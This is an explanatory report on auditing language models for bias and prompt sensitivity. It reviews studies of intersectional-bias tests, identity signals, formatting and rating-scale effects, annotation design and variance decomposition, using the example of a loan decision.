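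Audit results can also go out of date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models whether to invest in startups whose founders differed in gender, origin and university, and repeated the audit three times over 13 months, for a total of 248,400 calls. Only one of the four models in the first round was still available to the auditor under its old name a year later, and its pattern of bias had changed significantly. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. The direction of this preference was much more stable, appearing in all 16 runs across models and dates. For comparison, New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year.

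### Combinations of identities

Audits of people with several marginalised identities often report an *intersectional* bias when a combination fares worse than either identity alone. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, show that this rule doesn't detect interactions. Suppose a model attributes 3 more points of anxiety to women than to men, and 4 more points of depression to Muslims than to Hindus. If the two effects simply add, a Muslim woman gets both. On a graph of anxiety against depression, she is then

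$$\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$$

points away from a Hindu man. That is farther than 3 or 4, so the rule reports an intersectional bias although there is no interaction. With a single score the problem is even plainer, because separate penalties of 3 and 4 points add up to 7.

The usual rule can also miss an interaction. If being Muslim lowered the attributed anxiety instead, the two effects would partly cancel, and a real interaction could leave Muslim women closer to the Hindu man than a group with only one of the two identities. Telling interactions from additive effects helps in finding the cause, but additive effects also do harm, since a woman who loses 7 points to two separate biases is worse off than someone who loses 3 or 4 to one.

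Rahul and colleagues propose ADDIS, a method that fits a regression with a separate effect for every identity and no interactions, then measures how far the average answer for each pair of identities lies from the regression's prediction. To estimate how large a distance chance can produce, it keeps the predictions, randomly flips the signs of the regression's errors, and repeats the calculation 2,000 times. A common alternative, shuffling the identities among the people described, removes the separate effects along with the interactions, so it tests only whether identity matters at all.

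On synthetic datasets with 738 pairs of identities and no interactions, the usual rule with shuffling flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset, and ADDIS flagged 0.09. In datasets with planted interactions, ADDIS found 84% of them. The usual rule found 32% when it used the same chance test as ADDIS. With shuffling, the usual rule found 48%, but only 6% of the pairs it flagged were real interactions.

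For the real audit, Rahul and colleagues wrote descriptions of 10,000 invented Indian people who varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, religion and caste. Fourteen models answered 82 questionnaire items about each person's personality and mental health. On average across the 13 open models, ADDIS flagged 22 of the 738 pairs (3.0%) and the usual rule with shuffling flagged 52 (7.1%), with only about nine pairs on both lists. Most of the intersectional effects flagged by the usual rule failed the stricter ADDIS test, and the usual rule missed more than half of the pairs that ADDIS flagged.

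A third of the flags involved gender identity and sexual orientation, although these combinations made up less than 2% of the pairs. To confirm this result, Rahul and colleagues wrote four versions of the same description, changing "man" to "transgender person", "heterosexual" to "queer", both or neither. The interaction appeared in all 13 open models and was about five times as large as in a reference comparison where they didn't expect one. Using the same method, they found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models. The main audit had too few people in each combination of caste and class to test for this interaction, so an auditor with a particular combination in mind should test it directly.

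The individual findings are less certain than the overall pattern. Only about half of the flagged pairs reappeared in a fresh sample, and on answers rounded to whole numbers, ADDIS gave at least one false flag in 20% of the synthetic datasets. The effects can also be small. A typical model rated the anxiety of queer transgender people 0.28 points lower than predicted on a scale from 0 to 21, and rewording the prompts weakened or removed this difference in most models. The audit measured the traits that models attribute to people and didn't test whether these attributions lead to worse decisions.

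### The identity of the user

It can be hard to see when a model treats users differently, because the difference may be in the tone or detail of its advice instead of in a decision. Abeliuk and colleagues asked three models in Spanish for advice on nine subjects, giving the user a Chilean name associated with high or low social status. Most differences in the advice between the two groups of names were small and not statistically significant.

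The clearest differences concerned employment. GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to users with high-status names, by 0.48 standard deviations, while Qwen-2.5 wrote more positively to users with low-status names, by 0.37. Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone. The study compared many subjects and measures without correcting for the number of comparisons, so the employment results need confirmation.

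Tonneau and colleagues tested 14.8 million prompts in which users asked about their health, salary or legal rights. They compared each answer with the answer to the same question without any signal of identity. The changes depended more on how the prompt revealed the user's race than on which race it was. Changes for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the signal was of the same kind, but the correlation was only about 0.66 for users of the same race identified by different kinds of signal.

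An auditor who uses only one signal of identity, such as names or dialect, could easily be wrong about which group a model favors. Results from a single signal disagreed with the majority of signals in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Dialect was the least consistent signal, disagreeing with the majority in six of nine combinations of task and model. Names rarely disagreed with the majority, but they also produced little difference between groups on average.

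The race a model inferred usually predicted its answers better than the race the prompt was meant to signal. In a regression that included both, GPT-5.2's recommended salary differed by $1,239 between users it took to be Black and users it took to be White. The intended race accounted for a further $238, which was not statistically significant. This gives auditors another reason to ask what the model inferred.

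A loan audit can vary the identities of both the loan officer and the applicant, because a prompt can include the officer's profile and the applicant's name. Suppose a model adds 5 points to the applicant's score when the two belong to the same group and subtracts 5 when they don't. If half the officers come from each group, the applicant's identity has an average effect of zero, so an audit that left out the officer's identity could miss this bias.

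## What audits find about formatting and wording

Small changes in layout once had a large effect on language models' accuracy. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, changing only details such as capital letters, spacing, the separator after a label such as "Answer", and the style of numbering. It tried 10 formats per task and calculated the *spread*, the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. The sensitivity persisted in larger models, with more worked examples in the prompt, and after instruction tuning.

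The format could also change which model scored higher. When one of two Llama 2 models (13 and 70 billion parameters) led by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that another format would put the other model ahead by at least 2 points.

The spread grows with the number of formats the auditor tries. If accuracy across formats is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected spread is about 6 points with 10 formats and almost 12 with 320. This makes spreads from different studies hard to compare.

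### When the marking is at fault

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity came from the way researchers marked the answers. A common method for multiple-choice questions, which Sclar and colleagues mostly used, compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and ignores what the model would write. Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 templates and had another model compare each full answer with the correct one. For Gemma-2 on a set of science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 28 percentage points when answers were marked by option probabilities and 0.5 when they were marked by the other model.

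A model's accuracy can stay steady across templates even when its individual answers change. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others, but accuracy stayed steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Steady accuracy is enough for ranking models, but not for uses such as loan decisions, where a single answer matters to the applicant.

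A judge model also has its own prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent prompts for models that judge which response is better. GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the same response under both prompts on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 7 of 10. Ten questions is a very small sample, and choosing the better response is harder than checking an answer against a known one. When Hua and colleagues replaced their judge with a different model, their results barely changed.

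Some answers are marked wrong because the marking program can't read them. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) gave four models from 2024 the same questions in five templates, including one that required JSON, a standard data format. The gap between the best and worst template averaged 76 points for Phi-4 but only 2 points for Qwen-2.5-72B. Under the JSON template, Phi-4 usually put code-block markers around its answer. The program could read only 2.8% of these answers, and Phi-4's accuracy was 0.7%. Mehta also cut off every answer after 24 tokens, which may have enlarged some of the gaps because it left little room for a template that asked for reasoning first.

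An answer that a lender's software can't read is a real problem for the lender, but it isn't evidence that the model's decision about the applicant changed. The auditor should score unreadable answers separately, as with refusals.

### Equivalent wordings in newer models

*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes. It worded the question in five equivalent ways, such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" At least one wording changed the answer for 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and stereotype.

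Much of this instability appeared even when the wording stayed the same. On a smaller set of statements, 10.5% of answers changed across three different wordings, and 6.3% changed across three runs of the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero. The difference is about 4 points (95% interval 1.0 to 7.5). The interval includes zero if the analysis allows for each model contributing many related answers, so the effect of wording may not extend to other models.

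In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) tested creativity by asking 12 models for new uses for a plastic bottle. Paraphrasing the request, reordering it, adding typos or banning titles and colons had little effect on the originality of the ideas, though the ban on colons reduced the number of ideas and made more of them identical.

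*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML, which found that GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5 but still affected by it. None of these studies repeated Sclar and colleagues' experiment on the flagship models of late 2026. Punctuation probably affects average accuracy much less now than it did in 2023, but testing its effect on a particular decision is still worthwhile.

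### Rating scales

Changing the rating scale still has a clear effect. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, rate texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. The scales differed in the number of points (3, 5, 11 or 21), whether they allowed decimals, and whether they included negative numbers (such as −5 to +5 instead of 0 to 10). Jo and colleagues converted every score to a range of 0 to 1 and compared scales that differed in only one of these features. On average, changing one feature moved a text's score by about 0.10 and put about 20% of texts in a different third of the range.

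Toxicity ratings changed most. On scales with decimals, the models put 47% to 52% of comments in the most toxic third if the scale included negative numbers, but 12% to 22% if it did not. The models apparently treated zero as "not toxic", although the prompt defined the lowest number that way. A lender that asks a model to rate credit risk from −5 to +5 might get inflated ratings for the same reason.

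Rounding explains part of the average shift. If scores with decimals were spread evenly, rounding them to a 3-point scale would move them by 0.125 on average, close to the measured shift of 0.146. But rounding to a 21-point scale would explain only about 0.01 of the measured 0.078. Random variation probably explains some of the rest, but the comparisons don't include a repeat of the same scale, so its share is unknown.

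Jo and colleagues then analysed why some shifts were larger than others, using 1,200 estimates, one for each combination of 40 pairs of scales, three tasks, five models and two prompts (with and without a detailed rubric). The pair of scales explained 40% of the variance in the average shift, the task 30%, and the interaction between them 16%. The model explained 3% and the rubric almost nothing. Of the variance in the share of texts that changed category, the task explained 59%, its interaction with the pair of scales 16%, and the pair alone 9%.

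These percentages are shares of the variance among effects, not among scores. If all 40 changes of scale moved the scores by the same large amount, scale design's share would be zero, even though every score depended on it.

### Annotation design

Researchers also use language models to label texts, for example to estimate how many tweets contain hate speech. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. The definitions stayed the same, but the 12 task designs varied in three ways: whether the model gave the two labels together or separately (and in which order), whether it saw tweets singly or in groups of six, and whether it had to state its confidence. Reiter and colleagues ran every design three times and estimated how much each source of variation moved the percentage of tweets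 with each label:

| Source of variation | Offensive language, standard deviation in points | Hate speech, standard deviation in points |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tweets | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Repeated runs | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Task design, including its interaction with the model | 5.60 | 5.72 |
| Choice of model | 3.25 | 6.93 |
| All sources | 6.53 | 9.03 |

The total variance is 76.7 times the sampling variance for offensive language and 110.6 times for hate speech. Excluding variance from the choice of model, the factors are 57.7 and 45.5, respectively. A researcher who reported only the usual sampling error would therefore greatly understate the uncertainty.

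The factors also depend on the number of tweets, because sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. The factor for offensive language would be only about 9 with 300 tweets and more than 750 with 30,000, although the task design would shift the estimate by about the same number of points in both cases.

Human labels also depend on the task design. In an earlier study, people labelled the same tweets under five versions of the task, and the estimates had a standard deviation of 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. None of those versions asked for confidence. Across the six model designs that also didn't, the standard deviations were 4.6 and 5.1 points, or 1.4 and 1.9 times as large. These ratios are approximate because the human and model versions were not identical, but they are a fairer comparison than the inflation factors, which were 13 to 15 for humans and 76.7 and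 110.6 for models, because the model factors also include the choice of model.

Testing a design on people doesn't show how a model will respond to it. Asking for both labels together lowered the rate of offensive labels by 6.0 points among people but raised it by 2.7 points among models.

### Surveys, stereotypes and creative tasks

Some researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh (2026) varied the model, persona, question framing, style of standing instructions, temperature and number of worked examples. This gave 2,592 possible specifications, and they tested 600 on three items from a 2024 US election survey. On gun control, framing explained 16% of the variance in responses and the choice among six models explained 6.5%. On the other two items, the choice of model mattered most. The direction of the gap between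 the parties was consistent in 83% to 95% of cases, depending on the item, but on the well-posed items the gap was 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as among real respondents.

Gan and colleagues also tested seven models on all 24 combinations of three kinds of task and two levels each of perspective, role and sentiment. The kind of task explained 8.7% of the variance in the yes/no answers. Its interaction with sentiment explained 4.7%, and sentiment alone explained 1.0%.

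Haase and colleagues collected 100 responses from each of 12 models to each of 10 prompts. For the originality of the ideas, the model explained 41% of the variance, the prompt 36%, their interaction 12% and random sampling 11%. For the number of ideas, the model explained 51%, random sampling 34% and the prompt only 4%. The 36% for originality doesn't measure sensitivity to irrelevant wording, because the prompts included "You are the most creative person on the planet" and an instruction to avoid generic ideas, and a user who writes these presumably wants more original answers. The prompt's share would have been much lower if they had tested only the baseline prompt and the four small changes to it.

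### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The table collects the shares. Those for annotation design follow from the standard deviations above.

| Study and measure | What varies | Largest shares of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Jo and colleagues, size of shift | Average shift between two rating scales | Pair of scales 40%, task 30% |
| Reiter and colleagues, offensive language | Estimated percentage of tweets | Task design 74%, model 25% |
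| Reiter and colleagues, hate speech | Estimated percentage of tweets | Model 59%, task design 40% |
| Crainic and colleagues, gun control | Simulated survey responses | Framing 16%, model 6.5% |
| Gan and colleagues, stereotypes | Single yes/no answers | Task 8.7%, task with sentiment 4.7% |
| Haase and colleagues, originality | Average originality of one response | Model 41%, prompt 36% |

This doesn't show that annotation design matters more than the task in a bias test, or that prompts matter about as much as rating scales. Even the two rows from Reiter and colleagues can be misleading. Task design moved both estimates by almost the same amount, 5.6 and 5.7 points, but its share is much smaller for hate speech because the models disagreed more about it.

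The shares also depend on whether the researcher averages over the relevant inputs before calculating them. In the invented loan model, the officer's opinion explains 7.2% of the variance of individual scores. If the researcher first averaged over strong and weak applications, application quality would no longer contribute to the variance and the officer's opinion would explain 36% of it, with no change in the model. Reiter and colleagues compared percentages for one fixed set of tweets, so differences between tweets are not part of their total variance. Gan and colleagues analysed individual answers, so their total includes differences between statements.

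In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) had three models mark 153 undergraduate essays under 27 prompts and compared the marks with those of human examiners. For Gemini 3 Flash, the amount of detail in the marking criteria explained 57% of the variance in average error across prompts. It explained only 1.5% of the variance in an analysis of individual essays, because the essays differed so much.

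### Putting two effects in the same units

Unnormalised effects solve part of this problem. For a yes/no score with an average yes rate of $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, so a factor with a first-order share $S$ moves the yes rate by a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{S \cdot p(1-p)}.$$

For the task in Gan and colleagues' grid, $S$ is 0.087. If the models chose the stereotyped answer between 20% and 80% of the time, the task's effect has a standard deviation of 12 to 15 percentage points. In Reiter and colleagues' experiment, the task design changed the yes rate for offensive language by 5.6 points. The task in Gan and colleagues' grid, with a 9% share, therefore had at least twice the effect of Reiter and colleagues' task design, which had a 74% share.

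This comparison is rough. The effect of task design includes its interactions with the model, while the task effect in the stereotype test is averaged over models. The levels also differ, because asking a model to complete a sentence instead of stating whether it agrees is a bigger change than showing it six tweets instead of one. Reporting both effects in points puts them on the same scale, but the size of each still depends on the levels the researchers chose.

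The survey result can't be converted to a fraction of the scale without the variance of the responses. Jo and colleagues' shifts are already fractions of the scale, so a shift of 0.10 would be 10 points on the lender's scale from 0 to 100.

### Reusing an audit on another model

Corsi and colleagues varied the marking criteria, the information about how many essays usually get each grade, and the strategy for reaching a mark. The criteria had the clearest influence on Gemini's accuracy. The strategy had the clearest influence for GPT-5.4, with a share of 35%, while the strategy (32%) and the information about grades (24%) did for Claude Opus 4.6. They conclude that no single prompt design works for every model.

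The general conclusion is more reliable than the individual percentages. Each analysis used only 27 average errors, and the 95% intervals are wide: 29% to 78% for Gemini's criteria and 8% to 60% for GPT's strategy. Corsi and colleagues also analysed each model separately. A factor can be significant in one model and not in another even if its effects are similar in both. A direct test of whether the models differ would put all three in one analysis and estimate the interaction between model and factor.

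Other experiments find that the effect of a change in formatting or wording depends on the model. In Reiter and colleagues' data, showing tweets in groups of six raised the rate of hate speech labels in three models and lowered it in four. Haase and colleagues found that the "most creative person" prompt greatly improved the originality of Grok 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but hardly helped Llama 3.3 70B. Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that a format that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another.

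Jo and colleagues' results look more transferable, because all five models were sensitive to the rating scale and the choice of model explained little of the variation in the shifts. But they measured the absolute size of each shift, so two models that moved their scores by 0.10 in opposite directions would count as equally sensitive.

An auditor can therefore reuse the prompts, factors and code from an earlier audit, but should measure the effects again. Testing only the factors that mattered in the earlier audit is also risky. If an auditor had screened the three essay-marking factors on Gemini and kept only the criteria for an audit of GPT-5.4, the second audit would have left out the strategy, the only factor with a significant effect on GPT-5.4.

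Two audits can also look alike because neither is precise enough to reveal a difference. With 10,000 yes/no answers for each model, each average effect has a standard error of 1 point, and the difference between them has a standard error of 1.4 points. The auditor could reliably detect only a difference of about 4 points or more. If the lender's equivalence margin is 1.5 points, the new model needs its own equivalence test, even if the two estimates look similar.
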